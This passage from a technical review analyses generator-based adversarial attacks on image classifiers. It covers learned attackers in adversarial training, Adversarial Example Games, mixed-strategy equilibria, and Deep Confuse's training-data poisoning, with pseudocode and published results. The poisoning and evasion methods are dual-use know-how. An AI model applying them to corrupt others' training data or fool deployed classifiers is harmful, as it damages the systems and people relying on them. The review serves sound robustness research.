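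| FGSM, with penalty | 49.8 / 2.5 | 95.6 / 2.7 | 100 / 3.6 | 100 / 2.6 |

The penalty made little difference at the two smaller bounds but a great deal at $\epsilon=0.4$. Training against the attack network also gave fair protection from FGSM, which the classifier had not seen. The reverse was not true, as a classifier trained against FGSM failed almost completely against an attack network at $\epsilon=0.2$ and above. (Hamm and Mehra's own comparison lists higher FGSM errors for that classifier at the three larger bounds. Those figures match its worst result over several rounds of attacks, so the table here uses their separate results for a new attack.)

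The results on CIFAR-10 were very different. At bounds from 0.05 to 0.08, both methods of training against the attack network left errors of 24% to 27% against a new attack network, close to the undefended classifier's 22% on clean images. But their errors under FGSM were 72% to 78%, hardly better than the undefended classifier's 77% to 82%. This is probably because the small attack network was weak on colour images. Against the undefended classifier at $\epsilon=0.05$, it caused an error of 50%, compared with 77% for FGSM. However well the training converges, a min-max solution for a restricted set of attacks protects against those attacks and may do little against others.

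### Giving the attack network the classifier's gradient

Jiang and colleagues saw an even clearer failure on CIFAR-10 when they trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet together with what they call a naive attacker, a generator that sees only the image. The classifier was then 94.5% accurate on clean images and 0.01% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack.

A generator of this kind has no direct information about the current classifier, because its output $g_\xi(x)$ depends on the classifier only through the weights $\xi$, which were trained against earlier versions of it. Jiang and colleagues' naive attacker also receives no label, so it must infer the correct class from $x$.

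Their gradient attacker takes a second input, the gradient of the current classifier's loss on the clean image:

$$\delta=g_\xi\big(x,\;\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

Now the perturbation changes as soon as the classifier does, even with $\xi$ fixed. The gradient also carries information about the label. A generator could imitate FGSM by outputting $\epsilon$ times the sign of each gradient entry, and training can improve on that rule. The generator is in effect a learned optimiser, whose weights describe how to turn the classifier's gradient into an attack. Such a rule may stay useful for longer than a perturbation fitted to one version of the classifier.

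A two-step version computes another gradient at the attacked image and applies the same network again. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.2% after training with the gradient attacker and 54.3% with the two-step version. The PGD-trained baseline reached 47.0%, but that figure came from an earlier paper. The CIFAR-100 comparison is more reliable because Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves. The table also includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, another iterative search, and gives all accuracies as percentages.

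| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 62.7 | 23.8 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 1,355 |
| Gradient attacker | 62.2 | 28.7 | 26.7 | 29.7 | 623 |
| Two-step attacker | 61.0 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 32.3 | 825 |

Both learned attackers gave better robustness than PGD in less time, though clean accuracy was slightly lower. The learned attacks were also strong. On CIFAR-10, the two-step attacker reduced the accuracy of the classifier it had trained with to 52.7%, compared with 54.3% for 20-step PGD and 52.1% for 100-step PGD.

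Jiang and colleagues report that leaving out the gradient made training severely unstable. The naive attacker's failure could therefore reflect unstable training, a weak attack or both. Including the gradient did not solve every problem, and they also set a separate learning rate for each network, a GAN technique consistent with the theory that the follower should learn faster. A smaller attack network that downsampled the image was faster but less stable. When it received the gradient as input, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained against it had 53.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 51.2% obtained with the larger network. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 42.7% with the smaller network and 53.5% with the larger one, so a test with PGD alone would have favoured the worse defence.

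They also applied the method to a bilevel problem in which the attacker and the classifier have different objectives. In adversarial interpolation training, the attacker alters an image according to how its internal features compare with those of another image, and the classifier trains on the result with a softened label. Using a learned attacker raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 67.8% to 79.2% under 100-step PGD, and from 61.7% to 73.5% under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Accuracy varied a good deal with the attack, so a different or stronger one might lower these figures.

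GENADA attacks time series and applies its generator more times, although its target is frozen. It adds the generator's output to the series and feeds the result back into the generator. Training starts with two applications and adds one each epoch, but backpropagates through only the last few. In one example, the generator runs six times and the gradient passes through the last two. This limits the computation needed for backpropagation, which Jiang and colleagues limited by stopping at two steps.

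### Training the two networks in separate stages

*The Power of Many* (2025) trains the generator and the classifier it is meant to protect in separate stages, which removes the feedback between them. In the first stage, the generator trains against a classifier that receives new random weights at the start of every epoch and stays frozen until the next. The generator cannot rely on weaknesses specific to one set of weights, so it should learn perturbations that depend more on the data. In the second stage, the generator is frozen, and its perturbations serve as extra training data for a new classifier. Adversarial Example Games trains its generator against a whole class of classifiers to achieve similar generality.

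Neither stage can cycle as a two-player game can, because the random classifiers do not adapt to the generator in the first stage and the generator is fixed in the second. However, this means the new classifier trains against a fixed attack, and in Hamm and Mehra's first round that kind of training gave little protection against the next attack. A generator trained against many random classifiers may cover a wider range of attacks than a single FGSM step, but only an attack optimised against the finished classifier can test whether that range is wide enough.

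## Adversarial Example Games: a generator trained to fool a whole class of classifiers

An attacker who cannot see a target's gradients may still learn from its outputs by querying it, as in AdvGAN's dynamic distillation. Bose and colleagues study a setting they call NoBox, where the attacker has neither gradients nor query access. The attacker knows a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$ that contains the target, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data. The attacker can also train a surrogate from the same class.

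Their method, Adversarial Example Games (AEG), trains a generator and a surrogate against each other. Unlike AdvGAN's surrogate, this one learns to resist the attack. The real target takes no part in training. The objective is

$$\max_g\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $g$ outputs the whole attacked image, which must stay within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The generator receives random noise $z$ along with the image and label, so it can attack the same image in different ways. It moves first because a NoBox attacker must commit to an attack without seeing the target classifier, which could be the most robust one in the class.

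### The clean-data term

The term weighted by $\lambda$ is the surrogate's loss on clean reference data. It does not contain $g$, so it affects the generator only by changing the surrogate. With $\lambda=0$, the surrogate can become more accurate on attacked images at the expense of accuracy on clean ones, which real targets usually classify well. Bose and colleagues report that a non-zero $\lambda$ is essential for the most effective attacks.

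The objective itself suggests why. Let $v_\lambda$ be its value when the generator $g^*$ is optimal. No classifier in the class can bring the sum of the two terms below $v_\lambda$, so every possible target $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g^*(x,y,z)),y)\big]\;\ge\;v_\lambda-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The better the target does on clean data, the higher its guaranteed loss under attack.

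However, this guarantee is about cross-entropy and does not give an attack success rate. Suppose a ten-class classifier always gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others about 0.099. Its cross-entropy is 2.2, close to the 2.3 of a uniform guess, yet it labels every image correctly. Classifiers trained on clean data are usually more confident than this, so a high loss normally means errors.

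### When the order of moves does not matter

Proposition 1 states that the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value. It assumes that the loss is convex in the classifier's output, that the distance used to bound the attack is convex, and that the generator can produce any measurable attack within the bound. The class $\mathcal F$ must also be convex, so that averaging the outputs of two classifiers in the class gives another classifier in the class.

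A generator's objective is not generally concave in its weights, so the proof works instead with the distribution of attacked images and labels that the generator produces. The expected loss is linear in that distribution. The attacker can mix two generators by using the noise $z$ to choose randomly which one to run, so the possible distributions form a convex set. Bose and colleagues argue that this set is also compact, and then apply a minimax theorem by Ky Fan.

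The assumption about $\mathcal F$ holds for the class of all measurable functions and for linear classifiers on fixed features. It fails for networks of a fixed architecture, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally requires a larger network. Bose and colleagues do not prove the proposition for neural networks, but they expect networks to approximate the equilibrium well, because large ones can approximate any continuous function and the set they form is "almost convex".

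*Adversarial Example Games* also says that the proposition implies a Nash equilibrium exists. That requires some classifier to attain the minimum loss, which may be impossible. If a linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly after every allowed attack, then scaling up its weights keeps lowering its logistic loss toward zero, but the loss never reaches zero.

Training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists, and Bose and colleagues call convergence for neural networks an open question. They are hopeful because a Nash equilibrium is a stationary point of gradient descent-ascent. But the solution of the game $xy$ is also a stationary point, and alternating updates circle it without converging.

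### Logistic regression and the zero-weight condition

Proposition 2 covers linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss. Substituting the worst attack gives the problem

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\big].$$

If the solution $w^*$ has no zero weight, it forms an equilibrium with the full-strength attack $x-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$. This attack needs no randomness.

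The condition that no weight is zero ensures that $w^*$ stays optimal for the classifier once the attack is fixed. The fixed attack replaces the penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ with $\epsilon\,w\cdot\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$. If no weight is zero, the two expressions are equal near $w^*$, so the gradient under the fixed attack is zero at $w^*$. Because the problem is convex, $w^*$ is then the best response. If a weight is zero, the original penalty has a kink that holds it there, but the replacement does not. Since $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, the fixed attack leaves that feature unchanged, and the classifier can usually lower its loss by using it.

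An equilibrium can still exist, with a weaker attack on such features. Let $s$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label on an attacked example. For a feature $j$ with zero weight, the attacker should subtract $y\,c_j$, where

$$c_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,y\,x_j]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}.$$

This shift makes the gradient with respect to the feature's weight zero. It is always within the bound, because a zero weight is optimal in the penalised problem only when $|c_j|\le\epsilon$. If the features are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes, $c_j$ is the feature's mean in the positive class, which matches the equilibrium attack that Balcan and colleagues construct for support vector machines.

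Zero weights are common in data with many weakly predictive features, so the exception matters in practice.

### The hardest data for a class

Bose and colleagues define the $\mathcal F$-entropy of a distribution $p$ as the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in the class can achieve on it:

$$H_{\mathcal F}(p)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With $\lambda=0$, the optimal generator produces data with the highest $\mathcal F$-entropy it can reach. This maximises the loss that the best classifier in the class still has after training on the attacked data. With $\lambda=1$, the generator maximises the $\mathcal F$-entropy of an equal mixture of attacked and clean data.

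By Proposition 3, enlarging the class can lower the $\mathcal F$-entropy of a given dataset but not raise it, since a larger class may contain a better classifier. An attacker who is unsure of the target's architecture can choose a larger class to be safe, but may get a weaker guarantee.

"Adversarial Example Games" illustrates this with logistic regressions on the two-moons dataset, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. The regressions use linear, cubic and fifth-degree polynomial features, and a grid search finds the worst attack on each point. The attack moves every point in a class by the same amount when the classifier is linear, and pushes the corners of the crescents closer together when it is polynomial. The $\mathcal F$-entropy is lower for the larger classes, in line with the proposition.

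Each iteration solves the classifier's problem fully and then the attacker's. The same schedule cycled between two classifiers in the linear game, so the experiment illustrates how the best attack depends on the class but does not show that the schedule works in general. The $\mathcal F$-entropy gives only a lower bound on the value of the game. The current classifier's loss after a new attack gives the upper bound, and the classifier and attacker are near equilibrium only when the two bounds are close.

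### How the networks were trained

The image generator's encoder turns the image into features and a probability for each of $K$ categories, where $K$ is the number of classes. The generator samples one category, which Bose and colleagues suggest may act as a target class for the attack. The decoder combines this category with the features and the true label to produce a perturbation, which a scaled tanh layer keeps within $\epsilon$. Because sampling a category blocks gradients, training uses the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation. With ten classes, a trained generator can choose among at most ten perturbations for each image, while Proposition 1 allows any distribution of attacks.

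Both networks train with ExtraAdam, which adds extragradient steps to Adam. For each batch, the generator updates until it fools the surrogate or reaches 20 updates, and then the surrogate updates. In the theory for strongly concave problems, the faster player acts as the follower, so this schedule seems better suited to $\min_f\max_g$ than to the stated $\max_g\min_f$. The two problems have the same value under Proposition 1, but may not for neural networks.

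Bose and colleagues also found that adversarially training the surrogate consistently gave the most effective attacks. They suggest that a robust surrogate gives the generator a richer learning signal. They describe the option of training the surrogate on PGD examples from an earlier step, in which case it no longer responds only to the generator.

Bose and colleagues then tested the attack on classifiers that were not used in the game, most of which they had trained separately with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

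### Results on held-out targets

The baselines are iterative attacks on a fixed surrogate. The strongest is usually DI-Attack, which randomly transforms the image at each step so that the perturbation depends less on one model's details. The perturbation bounds are $\epsilon=0.3$ on MNIST and about $8/255$ on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images that the targets misclassified and includes the best baseline in each case.

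| Surrogate and target | AEG | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same architecture, different training data | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10, same architecture, different training data | 87.0 | 84.0 |
| MNIST, full training data | 98.9 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, full training data | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 to Inception-V3 | 88.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 93.7 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 to Wide ResNet | 85.2 | 58.8 |
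| CIFAR-10, target adversarially trained with PGD | 21.6 | 17.2 |

When the surrogate and target train on different data, AEG only ties with DI-Attack on MNIST and leads by three points on CIFAR-10. When the attacker has the full training data, three baselines beat it on CIFAR-10. Its largest gains come when the target's architecture differs from the surrogate's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it beat the best baseline by 26 to 32 points on all five target architectures.

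But the choice of surrogate matters. In an appendix, Bose and colleagues use a Wide ResNet as the surrogate and test two versions of AEG. The first caused an error rate of 40.8% on VGG-16 targets, compared with 69.1% for the best baseline. The second raised this to 86.2%, but on Inception-V3 it was still slightly behind the best baseline, with 89.2% compared with 91.5%.

Bose and colleagues also attacked classifiers defended by ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks made against other networks. On CIFAR-10, AEG caused errors of 41% to 52%, while the best baselines caused 29% to 42%. The CIFAR-10 classifier from Madry and colleagues' public challenge was much harder to fool. AEG raised its error by less than nine percentage points, from 12.9% on clean images. Bose and colleagues had the computing budget to train only one defended target per architecture, so these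 results do not show how much the error would vary between training runs.

The weak result on the Madry model may be partly due to the surrogates, which Bose and colleagues note were non-robust. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers and found that the attacks work better when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points more than undefended surrogates did.

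AEG was not among the nine attacks, but the finding also complicates its comparison with the baselines. An adversarially trained surrogate may help AEG against defended targets whether or not the game is near equilibrium. The surrogate cannot easily explain AEG's success against undefended targets, because defended surrogates did much worse than undefended ones against such targets in Fenaux and colleagues' tests.

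### Strong attacks without an equilibrium

A high success rate on held-out classifiers does not show that the game reached an equilibrium. Most of the targets were trained on clean data, so they were not best responses to the generator. An equilibrium attack has to remain effective after the classifier is trained against it.

The Madry-trained model is a more informative test. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, every optimal attack is a best response to every optimal classifier. An optimal generator would therefore cause as much loss on an optimally robust classifier as an attacker with full access to it. But in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, 20 steps of PGD with full access caused 53% error on a PGD-trained Wide ResNet, far above AEG's 21.6%. The generator, the classifier or both are probably far from optimal, unless the game between these networks has no equilibrium. The comparison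 is rough, because the two results come from different experiments and measure error instead of loss, and AEG's objective includes the clean-data term.

Later work suggests that AEG is a strong attack, at least on small images. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) compared it with six iterative attacks on eight CIFAR-10 targets, using eight source models and a larger bound of $15/255$. AEG had the highest success rate of the seven on every target, from 85.8% to 96.1%. Three of the targets were adversarially trained, but they do not seem to have been very robust at this bound, since ordinary PGD succeeded in 63% to 68% of attempts on them, compared with 49% to 64% on the undefended targets.

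Qin and colleagues' own method did better still, by 1 to 6 points on every target. They train a surrogate $M_\theta$ so that attacks on it also fool a set of fixed source models $F_1,\dots,F_N$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N\ell\big(F_i(\mathcal A(M_\theta,x,y)),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal A$ is an iterative attack on the surrogate. They differentiate through seven steps of a smooth version of PGD. Transfer tended to get worse with more than seven steps, which they attribute to the difficulty of unrolling a long attack. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker runs ordinary PGD on it.

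The source models never change, so no opponent adapts to the surrogate and there is no equilibrium to find. If the comparison is fair, an attack can transfer better than AEG without game-based training. But Qin and colleagues ran the baselines themselves while proposing a competing method, so an independent test would be more convincing. They left AEG out of their ImageNet experiments because training its generator on a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Bose and colleagues also describe scaling to ImageNet as a major challenge.

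*SoK* (2024), a review that compares attacks by the information they require, ranks AEG well above another generator-based attack on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence because the other attack's published test used a custom model, and the review treats that result as unreliable.

### Equilibria in which both sides randomise

In Proposition 1, only the generator can randomise. The classifier does not need to randomise if the loss and the class of classifiers are convex, because averaging the outputs of several classifiers gives a loss no higher than the expected loss from choosing one at random. This argument fails for the classification error because it is not convex. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error in the adversarial setting, and therefore studies games in which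 both players can randomise.

In their example, every input with label $-1$ is at 0 on a line, and inputs with label $+1$ are equally likely to be at $-1$ or $1$. The two labels are equally common, and the attacker can move each input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. One predicts $+1$ only to the left of $-\tfrac12$, and the other only to the right of $\tfrac12$.

Either classifier alone has an error of 100% under attack. The attacker moves the negative inputs into the region that the classifier labels positive. It moves the positive inputs to 0, or leaves them in place if the classifier already gets them wrong. If the defender picks a classifier at random for each input, a negative input can fool only one of the two, and the error falls to 75%. But if the attacker always moves the negative inputs to 1, the defender can switch to the left-hand classifier and reduce the error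 to 50%. To prevent this, the attacker moves the negative inputs left or right at random. The two random strategies then form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium depends on the defender having only these two classifiers. A third that always predicted $-1$ would have 50% error under any attack, because it would misclassify only the positive inputs. The value of the game therefore depends on the chosen class, as it does in AEG.

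Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising makes the order of moves irrelevant without any convexity assumption on the loss or the classifiers. The loss must be bounded, non-negative and measurable, and satisfy a continuity condition in the input. An optimal attack then exists, but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not. If it doesn't, the game has only approximate equilibria, to within any chosen tolerance. With a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

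They also give an algorithm for a finite list of $L$ classifiers. Each round finds the worst attack on the current mixture and measures every classifier's loss under it. The algorithm then takes a gradient step that shifts probability toward the classifiers with lower losses, and projects the result back to valid probabilities. If the loss is at most $M$ and the attack's estimated losses are accurate to within $\delta$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

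$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum. With four classifiers and the classification error as the loss, 10,000 rounds bring the second term down to 4 percentage points. Unlike in the linear game that cycled, the defender takes a small step each round instead of a full best response, and the worst-case loss is convex in the probabilities. The difficult part is the attack, since finding the worst one is usually NP-hard.

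The guarantee no longer applies when the classifiers are also learning. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks, alternating between training the networks against attacks on the mixture and updating the mixture's probabilities. Accuracy under attack was more than 1 point higher than with ordinary adversarial training of a single network. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and about 12 times as long with four. Since they report the better of two runs for each setting, the benefit of randomising is hard to judge.

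*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) limits each player to a list of existing attacks or defences, so the two sides don't have to be trained together. This gives a finite zero-sum game that linear programming can solve in polynomial time. However, the equilibrium covers only the listed strategies, so a new generator trained against the defender's mixture might still defeat it.

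## Deep Confuse: a generator that corrupts training data

Deep Confuse attacks a classifier by using a generator to add noise to every training image. A classifier trained on these images fails on clean ones. Feng and colleagues present this partly as a way to protect data. For example, the owner of a surveillance camera could add noise to stored photographs. The photographs would still look normal but would be of little use to a thief who wanted to train a classifier on them.

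Deep Confuse uses the bilevel objective of the corrupted-data problem. The attacker has no access to the test set, so it measures the victim's clean loss on the original versions of the training images.

### The claim that direct alternation fails

The obvious method is to alternate between training the classifier on noisy images by gradient descent and training the generator by gradient ascent on the classifier's clean loss. Feng and colleagues write that with this approach both networks "won't converge in practice", and they designed Deep Confuse to avoid the problem. Neither their preprint nor the version published at NeurIPS supports the claim with measurements from a directly alternating run, such as loss curves, gradient norms or final accuracies. The only learning curves come from classifiers trained afterwards on the finished data.

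Feng and colleagues also do not describe the alternating method that failed. Direct alternation, taken literally, never updates the generator in this problem, so they presumably tried a version in which the generator's gradient passed through a classifier update, as it does in Deep Confuse.

Later papers do not settle the matter. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) attributes "convergence issues" to the method's resemblance to a GAN. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) criticizes the method for lacking a theoretical guarantee of convergence. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) presents direct alternation as a "trivial solution" to the same bilevel problem, without mentioning that it might fail.

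### Algorithm 1: record a training run, then replay it

Deep Confuse repeats the following trial $T$ times, after giving the generator random initial weights:

```
theta_0 = new random weights

RECORD (generator fixed)
for i = 0, 1, ..., n:
    draw a batch (x_i, y_i) and store it with theta_i
    theta_{i+1} = theta_i - alpha_f * grad_theta loss(f(x_i + g_xi(x_i)), y_i)

REPLAY (generator changes)
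for i = 0, 1, ..., n:
    theta' = theta_i - alpha_f * grad_theta loss(f(x_i + g_xi(x_i)), y_i)
    xi     = xi + alpha_g * grad_xi loss(f_theta'(x_i), y_i)
```

In the first loop, a new classifier trains on noisy images while the generator stays fixed. Before each step, the algorithm stores the classifier's weights and the batch of images.

The second loop goes through the stored steps in order. At each one, the algorithm restores the classifier's old weights and computes the weights $\theta'$ that one training step with the generator's current noise would produce. It then updates the generator to raise the clean loss at $\theta'$. Feng and colleagues call the classifier's step a pseudo-update because the algorithm discards $\theta'$ and continues from the next stored weights.

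At the start of the replay, the noise is the same as in the recording, so $\theta'$ equals $\theta_1$. The generator then changes, but the stored weights still come from training on the old noise, so they become more out of date until the next trial records a new run.

The attacker wants a high clean loss at the end of training, but each pseudo-update measures that loss after only one step. The method would therefore also reward noise that slowed the classifier's early progress without doing lasting harm. Unrolling more steps would capture more of the delayed effects but require more computation.

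### The gradient through one pseudo-update

The pseudo-update is one-step unrolling from the stored weights $\theta_i$, which are constants. With $B(\xi,\theta)$ as the loss on a batch of noisy images and $A(\theta)$ as the loss on the clean ones, the generator's gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\xi A(\theta'(\xi))=-\alpha_f\,\nabla^2_{\xi\theta}B(\xi,\theta_i)\,\nabla_\theta A(\theta').$$

Holding $v=\nabla_\theta A(\theta')$ constant and differentiating the scalar $-\alpha_f\,v\cdot\nabla_\theta B(\xi,\theta_i)$ with respect to $\xi$ gives the same gradient without forming the matrix of mixed derivatives.

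This form also shows that the generator learns to lower the dot product between the classifier's gradient on noisy images and its gradient on clean ones. When the dot product is negative, a small enough gradient step that reduces the loss on noisy images increases the loss on clean images.

A generator that starts with no noise would get a zero response gradient from a fully trained victim. Replaying the whole run also avoids this, because it includes the beginning of training, when the clean loss still has a large gradient.

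The earlier example of a victim estimating a mean $\mu$ shows how this works. The attacker shifts every training point by $\xi$, and the victim's error is $u=\theta-\mu$. With learning rate $\alpha$, one training step changes the error to

$$u'=(1-\alpha)u+\alpha\xi.$$

The clean loss has gradient $u'$ and the mixed derivative is $-1$, so the generator's gradient is $\alpha u'$. This gradient is nonzero even at $\xi=0$, as long as the victim still has an error. The generator learns to shift the data in the direction of that error, which slows the victim's progress.

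### Algorithm 2: update a copy of the generator

Storing the classifier's weights at every step takes a lot of memory. Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has about 390,000 weights, and one pass through the 50,000 training images takes 782 steps at their batch size of 64. At four bytes per weight, the stored weights would need about 1.2 GB per pass.

Their second algorithm avoids this by keeping two versions of the generator:

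```
copy = xi
repeat T times:
    theta = new random weights
    for i = 0, 1, ..., n:
        draw a batch (x, y)
        theta' = theta - alpha_f * grad_theta loss(f(x + g_copy(x)), y)
        copy   = copy  + alpha_g * grad_copy  loss(f_theta'(x), y)
        theta  = theta - alpha_f * grad_theta loss(f(x + g_xi(x)), y)
    xi = copy
```

The original generator supplies the classifier's training data and stays fixed throughout the trial, while the copy changes at every step. The copy affects the classifier's data only after the trial, when its weights replace the original's. With the same batches and initial weights, the copy goes through the same updates as the generator in Algorithm 1's replay, so both algorithms produce the same result.

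Feng and colleagues compare this to the target networks used in Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a network to predict the future reward from each action. The training target includes the network's own prediction for the next situation, so every update also moves the target. A target network is an older copy of the network that supplies these predictions and stays fixed for many steps before it receives the latest weights. In Deep Confuse, the original generator similarly gives the classifier a fixed dataset to learn from.

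The analogy with target networks suggests that training will be more stable, but it does not prove convergence. A target network is an old version of the network that is learning, so the two have the same objective, while the generator and the classifier have different ones. Deep Confuse also restarts the classifier in every trial, which has no counterpart in the use of target networks.

### Results on clean images

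Feng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class subset of ImageNet (bulbuls, a kind of songbird, and jellyfish). The subset has 2,600 training images and 100 test images. They trained each generator for 500 trials and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with standard deviations where the paper reports them. The last column gives the victim's accuracy when its input is only the noise that the generator produces for a test image.

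| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Clean test images, after clean training | Clean test images, after noisy training | Noise alone, after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 95.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28 ± 0.17 | 28.77 ± 2.80 | 72.98 |
| Two-class ImageNet | 0.1 | 88.5 ± 2.32 | 54.2 ± 11.19 | 93.00 |

The victim's accuracy on MNIST is far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so it has learned to misclassify systematically. On CIFAR-10, the victim still does much better than chance.

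The attack's success on MNIST depends on the amount of noise and the share of training images that contain it. Accuracy fell sharply once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.15. One reviewer noted that the classifier resisted the attack when fewer than 60% of the images were noisy (NeurIPS, 2019). This limit matters less to an owner who can alter the whole dataset, but a thief could weaken the protection by adding clean images from elsewhere.

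Feng and colleagues also trained a generator to cause specific mistakes on MNIST, such as labelling each 1 as a 2 and each 2 as a 3. The generator lowers the victim's loss on the chosen wrong label instead of raising its loss on the correct one. The victim gave the chosen label to 79.7% of test images and the correct label to 1.48%.

### The spread on two-class ImageNet

Chance accuracy is 50% with two classes, so an average of 54.2% suggests the victims learned almost nothing useful. If the ten runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about 46% to 62%, which includes 50%.

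But not all the victims were close to chance. The standard deviation was 11.19 points, so if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about one victim in six would score above 65%. This matters to a data owner who wants to make the images useless, because a thief could train several classifiers and keep the best.

In *DeepConfuse*, their public code release, Feng, Cai and Zhou attribute the large variance to the small test set. The size of the test set can explain only part of the variance. Random guessing on 100 images has a standard deviation of 5 points, which would account for about a fifth of the observed variance. The classifiers trained on clean data used the same test images and varied by only 2.32 points. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from real differences between the classifiers trained on noisy data.

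Accuracy below 50% is not ideal for the owner either. If a two-class classifier is right only 30% of the time, the thief can reverse its answers and get 70% accuracy. The generator is trained to maximise the loss on clean data rather than to make predictions uninformative, so its training favours such classifiers.

### Why the noise misleads the victim

The test on noise alone shows that the noise carries a signal about the correct label. During training, the victim can reduce its loss by learning this signal instead of the content of the images. Clean test images lack the signal, so what the victim has learned no longer helps it classify them.

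The generator does not receive the label, so it must infer the class from the image and encode it in the noise. It can also do this for new images, since the victim classifiers' accuracy on noise from test images was close to or above their accuracy on noise from training images (95.62% on MNIST, 78.57% on CIFAR-10 and 88.87% on ImageNet).

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found that the signal is also very simple. A logistic regression fitted to CIFAR-10 images altered by Deep Confuse classified 98.99% of its training images correctly, compared with 48.04% when fitted to clean images.

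However, the noise test does not show that the victim ignores the images. If the victim ignored them, its accuracy on clean MNIST digits would be nearer 10% than 0.25%. Feng and colleagues' linear support vector machines may help explain why accuracy fell below chance. The weights learned from noisy digits pointed in the opposite direction to those learned from clean digits and put too much emphasis on the corners of the image. The corners of a clean digit are usually blank, so the weights there contribute little, and the reversed weights elsewhere determine the prediction. The convolutional network may fail for a similar reason, although Feng and colleagues did not test this.

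### Other classifiers and independent tests

The victim may train a different model from the one used to train the generator. On MNIST, Feng and colleagues tested the attack on larger and smaller convolutional networks, a random forest of 300 trees and a support vector machine. On the other two datasets, they tested it on several deeper networks. They report that the attack transferred well to these classifiers, which is expected if even a linear model can find the signal.

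Other groups have since tested the attack on CIFAR-10. *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators* (van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues, 2022) used the original code and hyperparameters, while Yuan and Wu trained the generator against their own network.

| Test by | Victim | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Five-layer convolutional network | 77.3 | 28.8 |
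| van Vlijmen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.1 | 13.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 92.4 | 22.7 |
| Yuan and Wu | Convolutional network | 78.1 | 44.8 |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong | Pretrained ResNet-50 | not given | 40.2 |

The attack worked in every test, but its strength varied widely. Liu and colleagues also tried four other architectures, and accuracy after noisy training ranged from 20.6% to 29.0%.

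Yuan and Wu's results on the other datasets were much weaker than the original paper's. Their MNIST victim was 46.2% accurate, compared with 0.25% in the original. Their ImageNet victim was 93.0% accurate, only three points below a classifier trained on clean data. Oddly, the MNIST noise made with a convolutional network did more damage to a fully connected network, whose accuracy fell to 15.5%.

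Part of the difference may come from when the victim stops training. In van Vlijmen and colleagues' test, accuracy peaked at 32.6% in the first epoch and fell to 13.3% by the sixtieth. Yuan and Wu stopped training early to avoid overfitting, which may have preserved some accuracy. They also used a different loss and different networks, and their generator may have trained less well. Both groups were proposing competing attacks, yet van Vlijmen and colleagues' test made Deep Confuse look stronger than the original paper did.

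The generator transfers less well to other datasets. When van Vlijmen and colleagues applied one trained on CIFAR-10 to two other datasets, victims still reached 97.4% accuracy on MNIST (100% after clean training) and 84.4% on a subset of ImageNet (89.6% after clean training).

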